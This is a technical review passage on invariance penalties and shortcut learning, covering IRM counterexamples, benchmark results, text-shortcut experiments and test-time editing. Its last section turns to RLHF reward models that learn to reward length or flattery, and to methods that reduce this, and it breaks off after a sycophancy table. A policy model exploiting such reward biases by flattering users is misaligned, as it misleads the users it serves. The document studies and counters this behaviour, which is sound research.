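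The first feature is zero in a third of examples everywhere. The second is zero in a share $\tfrac13+2\theta$, where $\theta$ depends on the environment. The losses of the two predictors are

$$R_e(0.3X_1)=0.47,\qquad R_e(0.3X_2)=0.47+0.09\,\theta .$$

If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, the second feature is informative more often and IRM selects it. But as $\theta$ approaches $\tfrac13$, this feature is almost always zero and the loss rises to 0.5, the same as for a model that ignores its input. The first predictor's loss stays at 0.47.

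The differences are small, but the example shows that a stable relationship with the label doesn't guarantee stable performance. Requiring the joint distribution of representation and label to stay the same across environments would select $X_1$. Kamath and colleagues consider this too strict in general, because no representation can satisfy it when label frequencies change between environments. V-REx would also select $X_1$ here, since the loss of $X_1$ is constant.

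### When even the core relationship changes

Sometimes no useful feature has a stable relationship with the label. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, require only part of the relationship to be stable. They look for a set of features $X_S$ for which

$$P_e(Y=y\mid X_S=x)=\rho_y\big(x,\psi_e(x)\big).$$

The function $\rho_y$ is the same in every environment, so a designer can learn it from the training data. The function $\psi_e$ may change, but it doesn't involve the label, so the designer can estimate it from unlabelled examples in the new environment.

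Their motivating example uses a feature that the label causes in the same way everywhere. Suppose a disease raises a blood marker. Among patients of a given age, the marker averages 8 in those who have the disease and 2 in those who don't, at every hospital. The disease itself may be much more common at some hospitals than at others. If patients of that age at a new hospital have an average marker of 3.5, the share with the disease must be

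$$\frac{3.5-2}{8-2}=25\%.$$

Here $\psi_e$ is the average marker value at each age at the new hospital, and $\rho_y$ is the formula that converts it into a probability. This calculation needs no diagnoses from the new hospital. IRM would have no invariant relationship to use, since the link between age and disease differs between hospitals.

The approach needs a feature like the marker, whose average depends on the label and whose relationship to the label never changes. A problem with three classes generally needs two such features. $X_S$ can also include other features if they are independent of the marker given the patient's age and diagnosis. If $X_S$ leaves out age, the method can fail, because the average marker value for each diagnosis then depends on the ages of the hospital's patients.

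Goddard and Xiang report that their algorithm outperformed standard and invariance-based methods on simulated data and on measurements from a physical light tunnel, where experimenters can change the causes directly. Unlike IRM, it needs unlabelled data from the new environment before it can make predictions there.

### Why sampling noise breaks exact invariance

The results so far mostly assume unlimited data. In a finite dataset, even a truly invariant predictor looks slightly different in each environment. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments in which shape has 25% label noise. They imitate sampling error by changing the noise rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and making similar changes to the colour rates.

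The best multiplier for the shape $X_1$ is its correlation with the label. Without sampling error, this is 0.5 in all three environments. With sampling error, the best multipliers are 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, so no single nonzero value is optimal everywhere. The constant zero predictor still satisfies the scalar condition exactly, and IRM with a scalar head selects it. Errors of this size are realistic, since a 25% noise rate estimated from 7,500 images has a standard error of half a percentage point.

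IRMv1 tolerates small violations because its penalty weight is finite. For predictors that use only shape, the best solution stays close to $0.5X_1$ until $\lambda$ reaches about 7,400, where it suddenly drops to almost zero. This threshold grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, because the squared sampling error shrinks at the same rate, so a designer with more data can safely use a stronger penalty. Kamath and colleagues also suggest increasing $\lambda$ with the sample size at a suitable rate, but there is no established rule for choosing it.

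In Wang and colleagues' experiments, increasing the penalty damaged stable features earlier with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. Multiplying derivatives from two independent batches, as Arjovsky and colleagues do, corrects the bias from small batches but not the difference between the whole dataset and the population it came from.

The full definition has the opposite problem on a finite set of photographs. It compares average labels across environments only for representation values that occur in more than one environment. If the network gives every training image its own value, there is nothing to compare, and a head that memorises the labels is optimal in every environment.

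Kamath and colleagues propose a relaxed version, $\varepsilon$-IRM, that allows the head's loss in each environment to exceed the minimum by up to $\varepsilon$. They leave open how to implement it for unrestricted heads. The relaxation also works only if shortcuts vary between environments by more than sampling noise would produce. In the three environments above, using the multiplier 0.5 for shape raises the loss by at most 0.00005 above the minimum. For colour, which disagrees with the label in about 10%, 20% and 30% of images, the best single multiplier is about 0.6 and raises the loss by up to about 0.02. Any $\varepsilon$ between these values would allow shape and exclude colour. If colour disagreed with the label in 20% of images in one environment and 21% in another, it would look about as stable as shape does here, and no choice of $\varepsilon$ could reliably separate them.

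## Tests on image and text benchmarks

The counterexamples show that invariance penalties can fail, but not how often they fail on data that was not designed to break or suit them. In many experiments so far, the designers of a method also chose the dataset, the settings and the baseline. Shared benchmarks reduce this problem by giving every method, including ERM, the same data and amount of tuning.

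### DomainBed and WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced the best-known benchmark, DomainBed, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Each dataset contains several environments, such as photographs and drawings of the same objects, and the model is tested on an environment it hasn't seen. Every method gets the same number of randomly drawn hyperparameter settings, and the standard way of choosing among them uses no data from the test environment. They tried fourteen methods on seven datasets, and none beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average.

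Ramé and colleagues drew the same conclusion in 2022 about IRM, V-REx and methods that match feature distributions. They named CORAL as the best of the older penalties on various tasks. CORAL compares the covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$ of the representation in two environments:

$$\Omega=\frac{1}{4d^2}\lVert C_1-C_2\rVert_F^2 .$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the representation, and the norm is the sum of squared differences between matching entries. Ramé and colleagues reported that Fishr was the only method to beat ERM on all five of DomainBed's real-image datasets. This is a stronger result than a win on Colored MNIST, but it comes from the method's designers.

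WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of naturally occurring distribution shifts, including some in text. According to a summary by Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training on WILDS. They also describe a 2021 study of IRM on MNLI sentence pairs, which found little benefit when each text genre was treated as an environment. IRM did better when the experimenters built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

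These benchmarks are good evidence that a penalty is unlikely to improve an arbitrary image classifier. They are weaker evidence about whether a penalty reduces reliance on shortcuts, because many of the test environments change the style of the images or where they were taken without reversing a correlation seen in training.

### Why the choice of λ can decide the result

Equal tuning budgets favour ERM, which has no penalty weight to tune. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) uses DomainBed's search ranges for IRM, drawing the penalty weight from between 0.1 and 100,000 and the number of steps before the full penalty starts from between 1 and 10,000, both on a logarithmic scale.

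Suppose IRM works on some dataset only if both settings are within a factor of two of their ideal values. A random draw then succeeds about 1.5% of the time, and at least one of 20 draws succeeds about 26% of the time. A disappointing result could mean that the penalty is useless or that the search missed the right settings, but the practical outcome is the same for a designer with the same search budget.

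The search also needs a rule for picking the best run. Picking the run with the highest accuracy on held-out data that resemble the training data is the obvious rule, but it favours models that use a shortcut, which raises accuracy on those data. In nine text experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues, described below, this rule would have chosen ERM over IRM every time. ERM was 2.2 to 11.7 points more accurate on training-like data but 6.9 to 58.1 points less accurate once the shortcut reversed.

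Comparing models by worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy can reverse which one is better. In the earlier least-squares example, penalising the background weight slightly lowered average accuracy but made errors on cows on sand much rarer, so the penalised model had higher worst-group accuracy.

Selecting by worst-group accuracy has two drawbacks. It requires nuisance labels for the validation data, which the designer could also use to balance a training set. It is also noisy. If the rarest group has 50 validation examples and the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is nearly 6 points, so the best of 16 runs may have scored highest by chance.

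A third option is to choose λ on data where the shortcut has already reversed, as Grunenwald and colleagues did for their nine experiments. This shows what IRM can achieve with a good λ, but not that someone without such data would find that λ.

### When the source of the data predicts the label

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares penalties with several methods that change the training data or its weighting. It studies *provenance shift*, in which the link between a text's source and its label changes after deployment. For example, one hospital may have supplied mostly notes that mention drug abuse because researchers searched for such notes. A model that recognises the hospital's style then overestimates drug abuse when the hospital begins sending all its notes.

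Two simple alternatives to a penalty balance the groups, which are the combinations of label and source. *Upsampling* repeats examples from rare groups, and *downsampling* discards examples from common ones. A third alternative, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\mid \text{group } g\big].$$

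In practice, group DRO keeps raising the weights of the groups with the highest losses during training. Suppose one model for the 1,000 cow and camel photographs has a loss of 0.1 on the 900 usual pictures and 0.9 on the 100 unusual ones, while another has a loss of 0.25 on all of them. The first model is better under ERM, because its average loss is only 0.18. The second is better under balancing, because the first model's average rises to 0.5 when both groups count equally. The second is also better under group DRO, which compares the models' worst group losses, 0.9 and 0.25.

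Tan and colleagues used three text-classification tasks, each with data from two sources. In training, about 20% of the examples from one source and 80% from the other were positive. They reversed these shares in the test data but kept the overall share of each label and each source the same. For each method, they tried 16 random settings, selected the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, and repeated the training with five random seeds. The table shows worst-group accuracy after the reversal.

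| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Mortality from clinical notes | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| CORAL | 85% | 40% | 49% | 58% |
| MMD penalty | 85% | 38% | 51% | 58% |
| Adversary | 85% | 36% | 52% | 57% |
| Adversary, given the label | 87% | 37% | 45% | 56% |
| Group DRO | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |
| Last-layer retraining | 85% | 35% | 58% | 60% |
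| Upsampling | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Downsampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

No penalty clearly beats ERM, since most of these results vary by 2 to 6 points between seeds. Downsampling does best on average, even though it throws away 60% of the training examples at these proportions. The pattern is similar when the nuisance is sex, race or text genre instead of the source. Even downsampling leaves worst-group accuracy on the mortality task below 50%.

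This may be partly because the setting violates the assumptions of several penalties. Suppose a phrase appears in 90% of the notes that mention drug abuse and 10% of the others, at both hospitals. At the hospital where 20% of notes mention drug abuse, 69% of the notes containing the phrase mention it. At the other hospital, where more notes mention drug abuse, the figure is 97%. The phrase is a good core feature, but IRM with the hospitals as environments would still penalise it. Grunenwald and colleagues describe the same conflict for any task in which the label causes the text and the label's frequency differs between environments.

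Marginal matching is also the wrong goal here, because Zhao and Gordon's bound limits a classifier with the same positive rate in both sources to at most 70% accuracy on the training data. Giving the adversary the label avoids this limit, but that method had the lowest average of the ten, so the assumptions can't fully explain the results.

Tan and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy after the reversal never came close to its earlier level at any point during ERM training, so better model selection would not have helped. Across five ERM runs per task, worst-group accuracy on training-like data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the reversal. Five runs are too few to settle this, but the result is a reason not to rely on a validation score alone. The size of the shift was a much better predictor, explaining 86% to 97% of the variation on the three tasks. Tan and colleagues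 therefore recommend resampling the test data to simulate several strengths of shift before deploying a model.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and Spawrious

The penalties initially look much better on images. Medina and colleagues compared them on Waterbirds, on CelebA (the celebrity photographs with hair colour as the label and gender as the nuisance), and on Spawrious, a newer set of generated pictures where dog breeds appear on different backgrounds at test time than in training. Their own method, eX2L, trains a second classifier to recognise the nuisance and penalises overlap between the image regions that most influence the two classifiers. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

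| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Spawrious, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 23.7% | 39.6% | 54.9% |
| IRM | 84.4% | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| CORAL | 85.4% | 82.4% | 53.7% |
| MMD penalty | 85.6% | 81.3% | 54.4% |
| Adversary | 85.4% | 80.9% | 55.4% |
| Group DRO | 86.0% | 84.1% | 54.4% |
| eX2L, best version | 87.5% | 84.1% | 66.3% |

The gains of about 60 points on Waterbirds are not a fair measure of the penalties, because only ERM drew its batches at random from the training data. The other methods sampled equally from each environment or each group. Medina and colleagues had also changed the make-up of the dataset. On the usual version, Kirichenko and colleagues' ERM network reached 74.9%. Very different penalties scored within two points of each other, which suggests that something they share, such as the sampling, accounts for much of the gain.

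An ablation of eX2L supports this suspicion. With the penalty unchanged, one version's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds validation data rose from 53.4% with random batches to 85.7% with group-balanced batches, and another's rose from 18.1% to 85.7%. The ablation has no ERM baseline with group-balanced batches, so it is unclear how much the penalty adds.

On the hard version of Spawrious, the older penalties didn't improve on even this weak baseline, and IRM was about 20 points worse. The 66.3% for eX2L is the best of five versions, the worst of which scored 38.0%, and the result varied by almost 9 points between seeds. With a stronger image network, eX2L's lead over group DRO shrank from about 12 points to 2.8.

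Medina and colleagues also measured how much the nuisance still affected the representation. They used the squared distance between group means, a linear version of the MMD. The results show that accuracy can rise while the representation still encodes the nuisance, and that removing information from the representation need not raise accuracy:

- On Waterbirds, the distance between land and water backgrounds was 144 for ERM and 128 for group DRO. Group DRO thus had a much higher worst-group accuracy, although the background was still plainly encoded. eX2L reduced the distance to 20, but its best version was only 1.5 points more accurate than group DRO.
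- On Spawrious, the adversary reduced the distance between environments from 19.1 to 3.6, but its worst-group accuracy was only half a point higher than ERM's.

These distances depend on the scale of the activations, so the exact ratios mean little, but the comparison agrees with Deng and colleagues' results for a group DRO network on the celebrity photographs.

Some newer methods do not need nuisance labels. In *Regulating Internal Alignment Flows for Robust Learning Under Spurious Correlations*, Dwivedi, Kalagond and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shrink the contributions of the neurons that most strongly support each class. They report better worst-group accuracy than ERM on benchmarks including Waterbirds and CelebA, with less than 5% training overhead. The method assumes that the most influential neurons tend to encode shortcuts. As with SITAR, this could fail when the core feature is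 more concentrated than the shortcut.

### What last-layer retraining implies

On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues needed to retrain only the last layer, because the ERM network had already learned to recognise the birds. Using a penalty to reshape the whole representation would have meant solving a harder problem than necessary.

This suggests a test that takes little compute and needs only a small balanced dataset. The tester freezes all but the last layer of the ERM network, retrains that layer on the balanced data and measures worst-group accuracy. If accuracy is high, the network had already learned the core features and the original last layer was the problem. If it stays low, the representation may lack the features the task needs, or the balanced dataset may be too small to train a good last layer.

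In Tan and colleagues' tests, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy on the hate speech task from 51% to 58%, close to the result of balancing the whole training set. On the mortality task, it scored 35%, no better than ERM's 37%, whereas balancing the whole training set reached 47%. On this task, the network may need balanced data while it is learning its features, though the 35% varied by 9 points between seeds.

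The methods also differ in the information they need:

| Method | What the designer must know |
|---|---|
| Balanced sampling, group DRO | The nuisance value of every training example |
| Last-layer retraining | The nuisance values for a smaller, balanced dataset |
| IRM, V-REx, Fishr | The environment of every training example |
| Rewriting inputs at test time | What the nuisance is and how to edit it |

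IRM is most attractive when the designer has environment labels but can't identify the shortcut. Comparing it with group DRO on a dataset with known groups doesn't test this advantage, but the advantage largely disappears if the designer needs nuisance labels to choose the penalty weight λ.

### IRM on nine text shortcuts

Grunenwald and colleagues tested whether IRM can correct the last layer using environments alone. They froze DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, and trained only a linear classifier on its 768-dimensional representations. ERM and IRMv1 therefore used the same features and trained the same layer.

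They combined three datasets with three ways in which a shortcut can arise. The tasks were to predict whether a book review is helpful, which of four topics a news article covers, and whether a film description is of a thriller or a romance. The shortcuts arose as follows:

1. The label determines the shortcut. The experimenters inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before function words throughout the text. It matched the label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. They also made 20% of the training labels wrong.
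2. A hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. The word reflected this variable with 1% errors in one environment and 10% in the other.
3. Selection creates the correlation. The experimenters inserted nothing but chose examples so that an existing property, such as the star rating or the length of the text, fitted the label in 70% or 90% of cases.

The test data reversed each shortcut completely. The table gives accuracy on these data, first for ERM and then for IRM.

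| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden variable | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better than ERM in all nine cases, often by a wide margin. The conditions favoured IRM, since the classes were balanced in every environment, the shortcut was strong and unstable, and λ was chosen on reversed data. IRM's advantage usually grew with the difference between the training environments. When the environments did not differ, IRM behaved like ERM because there was no difference to detect.

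Noisy labels increased IRM's advantage over ERM. As the share of wrong labels in the book reviews rose from zero to 25%, ERM's accuracy with the first kind of shortcut fell from 41.2% to 6.1%, while IRM's stayed at about 67%. But on news articles with no wrong labels, ERM reached 80.7%, while IRM with the default λ of 100 reached only 73.3%. This fits Arjovsky and colleagues' expectation that ERM does well when the core feature nearly determines the label.

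The hidden-variable results need checking. In the search for λ, whose results average over different shortcut strengths, ERM beats IRM in all twelve hidden-variable settings, by 1 to 3 points even at the best λ. On news topics, ERM scores between 78% and 88% in this search, compared with 24.4% in the main experiment. Grunenwald and colleagues write that IRM always wins and don't explain the discrepancy. The results for the other two kinds of shortcut don't have this problem, so they are the main evidence for IRM.

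A further experiment used a correlation that was already in the data. Bias in Bios contains about 400,000 short biographies, in which some professions are mostly male and others mostly female. Grunenwald and colleagues built ten tasks from it, each with two professions. The person's gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of examples in one training environment and 80% in the other, and never in the test data. They again mislabelled some examples, this time 25%, because the professions were otherwise too easy to recognise.

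Average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM, and all ten pairs improved. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies (28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (58.4% to 85.3%). ERM gains less from using gender when the text contains strong evidence about the profession. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

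### Names that already carry meaning

The words "moon" and "sun" have no obvious connection to the quality of a book review, but actor names are harder to ignore because a language model may already associate them with particular films or opinions. Grunenwald and colleagues trained a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative after replacing an actor's name in 5% of them, usually with Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The name always matched the label in one environment and matched it 85% of the time in the other.

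The test used three versions of each review: the original, one with the name that agreed with its label, and one with the misleading name. The table shows how many percentage points the misleading name lowered accuracy by in each class. The average sizes are the means of the two columns before them, ignoring sign. The last column gives accuracy over all three versions.

| Training | Loss on negative reviews (Freeman) | Loss on positive reviews (Sandler) | Average size | Overall accuracy |
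|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 | 73.9% |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.7 | **74.5%** |
| IRM, λ = 25 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 74.0% |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.3 | 73.2% |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 12.4 | −0.1 | **6.3** | 72.6% |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 14.8 | −5.1 | 10.0 | 70.4% |

Every penalty clearly reduced the influence of the names, but overall accuracy was highest at λ = 10, where most of the shortcut remained. That accuracy was 0.6 points above ERM's, which is about the size of the variation between seeds, so it may not be a real improvement.

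At λ = 100 the effect on positive reviews reversed, and adding Sandler's name made the classifier 5.1 points more accurate on them. Freeman's name still made it less accurate on negative reviews, so both names now pushed predictions towards "positive". Grunenwald and colleagues' main measure is lowest at λ = 100 (4.9 points) because it averages the two signed losses, which partly cancel. The average of the losses' absolute values is lower at λ = 75 than at λ = 100. Raising the shared penalty weight evidently weakened the two names' effects at different rates, perhaps because the frozen language model represents the names differently.

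Overall accuracy also doesn't show the large improvement on reviews where the name was misleading, from 57.4% with ERM to 67.1% with λ = 100. Accuracy fell from 87.0% to 72.6% when the name agreed with the label, and from 75.9% to 71.6% on the original reviews. The first drop is expected if the model ignores the name, but the drop on the original reviews suggests that the penalty also removed useful information about sentiment.

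The best λ also depended on how common the replaced names were. When 10% of the training reviews had them, λ = 10 gave the highest overall accuracy. At 25%, λ = 25 and λ = 50 tied for the best result, about a point above ERM. A designer would therefore have to retune λ if the shortcut became more common.

### Editing the input at test time

If the designer can edit the nuisance, there may be no need to retrain the model. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* creates one version of a text for each nuisance value $s$, runs the trained model $f$ on all of them and averages the predictions:

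$$\hat f(x)=\sum_s w_s(x)\,f\big(x_{Z=s}\big).$$

With fixed weights and perfect edits, the result can't depend on the original nuisance value. The average also ranks examples correctly if the label and the nuisance leave separate traces in the text and the model has learned the training distribution. In that case, the nuisance adds a constant to the log-odds of the label:

$$b(s)=\log\frac{P(Z=s\mid Y=1)}{P(Z=s\mid Y=0)} .$$

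Suppose 95% of attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of paralegals are women. Then $b$ is about 2.94 for men and −2.94 for women. If the rest of a biography implies an 80% chance that its subject is an attorney, the model gives a probability of 98.7% for the male version and 17.4% for the female one. Their average is 58%, which is the same for both sexes but much too low compared with 80%.

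The correct weights are the probabilities of each gender given the rest of the biography, here 77% and 23%. The weighted average is $0.77\times98.7\%+0.23\times17.4\%=80\%$. The method can estimate these weights from the probability that the language model assigns to each edited text. This works only if the model has learned the text and the labels from the same data, and if the edits are equally natural.

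The experiments used six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, trained on the attorney and paralegal biographies with this strong link to gender and tested on data where the link was reversed. The table gives the AUROC, with separate columns for training that covered the whole text and training that covered only the label.

| Method | Trained on text and label | Trained on label only |
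|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Equal weights | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Weights from the language model | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Training on balanced data, no edits | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Equal weights come close to balanced training in both columns, without any labelled data or retraining. The estimated weights improve results in the first column, mainly by making the probabilities more accurate, but worsen them in the second, where the model has not learned how common each kind of biography is. The second task was grading maths solutions that came with a user's opinion. There, equal weights raised the AUROC of a model trained only on the label from 0.08 to 0.68, while balanced training reached 0.79.

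The comparison doesn't include an invariance penalty, and Grunenwald and colleagues' result on the same two professions comes from a much smaller, frozen model, so the comparison can't show that editing beats IRM. It does show that a designer who can name and edit the shortcut has a strong alternative to a penalty. Editing requires an extra model call for each nuisance value and a reliable editor, which for the biographies was a separate large language model, Claude Opus. Replacing a name and some pronouns is also much easier than changing a writing style that runs through a whole document.

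## Length, flattery and style in reward models and activation probes

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The reward model learns to score the chosen answer $y_w$ above the rejected answer $y_l$.
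3. The language model, now called the policy, trains to produce answers with high scores.

The second step minimises the preference loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

People often prefer longer answers because these tend to contain more detail, so the reward model can learn to reward length itself. It can also learn to reward agreement with the user, or sycophancy, if the people comparing answers favour those that flatter them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove such preferences.

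The third step amplifies them. It trains the policy to maximise its average score minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the original language model. At the optimum, the probability of an answer with score $r$ is its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled, so a small $\beta$ turns small differences in score into large differences in behaviour.

Suppose the original answers average 300 tokens (word pieces) with a standard deviation of 100, and the reward model adds 0.001 to the score for each token. If two otherwise equal answers differ by 100 tokens, the reward model gives the longer one only a 52.5% probability of being preferred, a bias that would hardly show in a test. But if lengths are normally distributed and nothing else in the score depends on length, training with $\beta=0.05$ raises the average length to 500 tokens, an increase of $0.001\times100^2/0.05=200$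 tokens, or two standard deviations.

### Three penalties and the labels they need

Wang and colleagues' method, causal rewards, sorts answers into bins by the value of the nuisance, such as length. It then penalises differences between the bins' score distributions, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\,P_{m'}(r)\big).$$

Here $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. The method requires a nuisance value for every answer. For length, a program can count words, but flattery is harder to label. The unconditional version compares all answers, which enforces marginal independence. The conditional version compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers, and rejected answers only with rejected ones.

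Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, need only one label per pair, such as whether the chosen answer is the longer one. Their method, DIR, subtracts the rejected answer's representation from the chosen answer's to get $\Delta_i$ for pair $i$. A small classifier $q$ tries to predict the label $b_i$ from this difference, and the reward model minimises

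$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i\mid\Delta_i)-\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j\mid\Delta_i)\Big],$$

where $B$ is the batch size. The first term in the brackets measures how well the classifier's output fits the pair's own label, and the second how well it fits the labels of the whole batch. The two cancel if the classifier's output is the same for every pair.

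When the classifier is accurate, the penalty is an upper bound on the mutual information between the difference and the label. Suppose both labels are equally common, and the classifier is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. The penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$) is then about 0.88, while the true mutual information is 0.37. Training alternates between updating the classifier and updating the reward model, much as in adversarial training.

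The reward model can still rank answers correctly under this penalty. The penalty discourages it from scoring the chosen answer above the rejected one by a wider margin when the chosen answer is longer. But the label doesn't record how much longer, so a difference of ten words counts the same as one of a thousand.

Li and colleagues object that an MMD penalty can force the scores of answers together even when the answers differ in quality. They wrongly describe causal rewards as matching chosen answers to rejected ones, but their objection still holds when long and short answers differ in quality. They did not test the method because its code was not public.

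CausalRM, from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, uses no nuisance labels. It splits the representation into a "causal" part $z_c$ with 128 coordinates and a "non-causal" part $z_n$ with 512. Only $z_c$ reaches the head that computes the score. The encoder minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1 K(z_c)+\lambda_2 K(z_n)+\lambda_3\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}-\lambda_4\mathcal L_{\text{adv}} .$$

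The two $K$ terms limit how much information each part holds, and $\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in reconstructing the original representation from both parts. $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an adversary trained to predict people's choices from $z_n$. Gradient reversal trains the encoder to increase this loss.

The adversary removes information about the preference from $z_n$, but nothing in the loss specifically removes length from $z_c$. If length helps to predict which answer people chose, keeping it in $z_c$ lowers the preference loss, and the adversary pushes it out of $z_n$. Only the limit on information in $z_c$ discourages keeping length there, and length takes little information to store. CausalRM therefore has the same weakness as Jaiswal and colleagues' method without labels, which can't distinguish a predictive nuisance from a core feature.

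### Do the scores depend less on the nuisance?

For naturally occurring length bias, the improvement is modest. Li and colleagues trained reward models on about 80,000 pairs and measured the correlation between score and length on a separate benchmark. The correlation was 0.533 for an ordinary reward model and 0.468 with their penalty, the lowest of the methods they compared. Length therefore accounts for 28% of the variance in the ordinary model's scores and 22% with the penalty.

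The chosen answers in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the ordinary model can't simply have learned a preference for length from these pairs. It may have got it from the language model it was built on, or longer answers in the benchmark may be better.

Planted shortcuts are easier to remove. Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 40% of the training pairs, and the answer with the phrase was the chosen one in 70% of those pairs. On test pairs where only the rejected answer had the phrase, accuracy was 82.6% for an ordinary reward model and 88.6% for one trained with the penalty. But the penalty also raised accuracy on unaltered answers, from 87.0% to 89.8%, when the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected training answers and there was no shortcut to remove. Part of its benefit may therefore come from general regularisation.

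Li and colleagues created a formatting shortcut by mislabelling only about 2% of the training pairs, so that answers in bold or in list form counted as better. The model trained without the penalty then preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With the penalty, these figures fell to 51.2% and 52.0%, where 50% means no preference. Deleting the mislabelled pairs worked about as well on this measure (49.0% and 52.5%), but that model scored lower on a general benchmark.

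Yang and colleagues tested for length bias on mathematical solutions, where the ordinary models gave *lower* scores to longer answers. A fixed deduction per word would have made this bias worse. CausalRM's average score hardly changed with length, and its standard deviation across length groups was 0.03. Such a small spread is good evidence of reduced bias only if the models' scores are on the same scale.

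They also planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. When the phrase appeared at random in the test answers, the ordinary model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data. The drop was 4.0 points for InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the representation without splitting it, and 1.7 points for CausalRM. CausalRM's loss doesn't explain its smaller drop, because a short phrase that predicts the preference is the kind of feature that $z_c$ should keep. The phrase is also a stock opening that doesn't agree with or flatter anyone.

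Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, compared causal rewards with their own method, CARD. They had no part in developing causal rewards, but they were testing a rival to it. CARD first trains an autoencoder that splits each text's representation into a bias-free part and a spurious part. Its loss combines three terms:

- the error in reconstructing the text,
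- a term that fits the representation to a distribution that depends on the nuisance label $S$, and
- a penalty on dependence between the bias-free part and $S$, measured with the Hilbert–Schmidt criterion.

A small reward model then trains on the bias-free part alone. Ng and colleagues prove that this part can be recovered up to an invertible transformation under certain assumptions, chiefly that the text determines its hidden features and that the spurious features vary enough with $S$.

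A second theorem shows that using several annotators instead of nuisance labels recovers the features that all the annotators use. But if every annotator likes long answers, this approach would treat length as a core feature.

The experiments added either an agreeing phrase or a link between a review's topic and its sentiment, then varied the strength of the link at test time. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the strengths tested.

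| Reward model | Agreeing phrase | Review topic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Causal rewards | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Causal rewards barely helped with the review topic, as the training data would lead one to expect. Positive reviews mentioned a shoe's colour and negative ones its size, so a rule based on the topic gave the same scores as a correct rule. No penalty computed from those scores can distinguish the two rules, although a penalty on the representation can in principle.

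On the topic data, most of CARD's improvement over the ordinary model came from using the autoencoder's representation, rather than from removing bias. The ordinary model reached 0.31, a reward model that used both parts of CARD's representation reached 0.55, and one that used only the *spurious* part reached 0.53. Dropping the spurious part from the two-part model added 0.05 and reduced the average bias score from 0.42 to 0.15. These are small networks built on BERT, and Ng and colleagues didn't use any of them to train a policy.

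### Do the trained models give better answers?

A reward model can become less sensitive to a nuisance without producing a better policy, so the policy needs its own test. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on questions where the user suggests an answer. In 80% of the training pairs, the chosen answer began with "Yes, you are right."; in the rest, the rejected one did. They sampled 50 answers to each test question and counted the questions for which all 50 contained the phrase:

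| Reward model | Questions with the phrase in all 50 answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Causal rewards, unconditional | 62.64% |
| Causal rewards, conditional | 19.78% |

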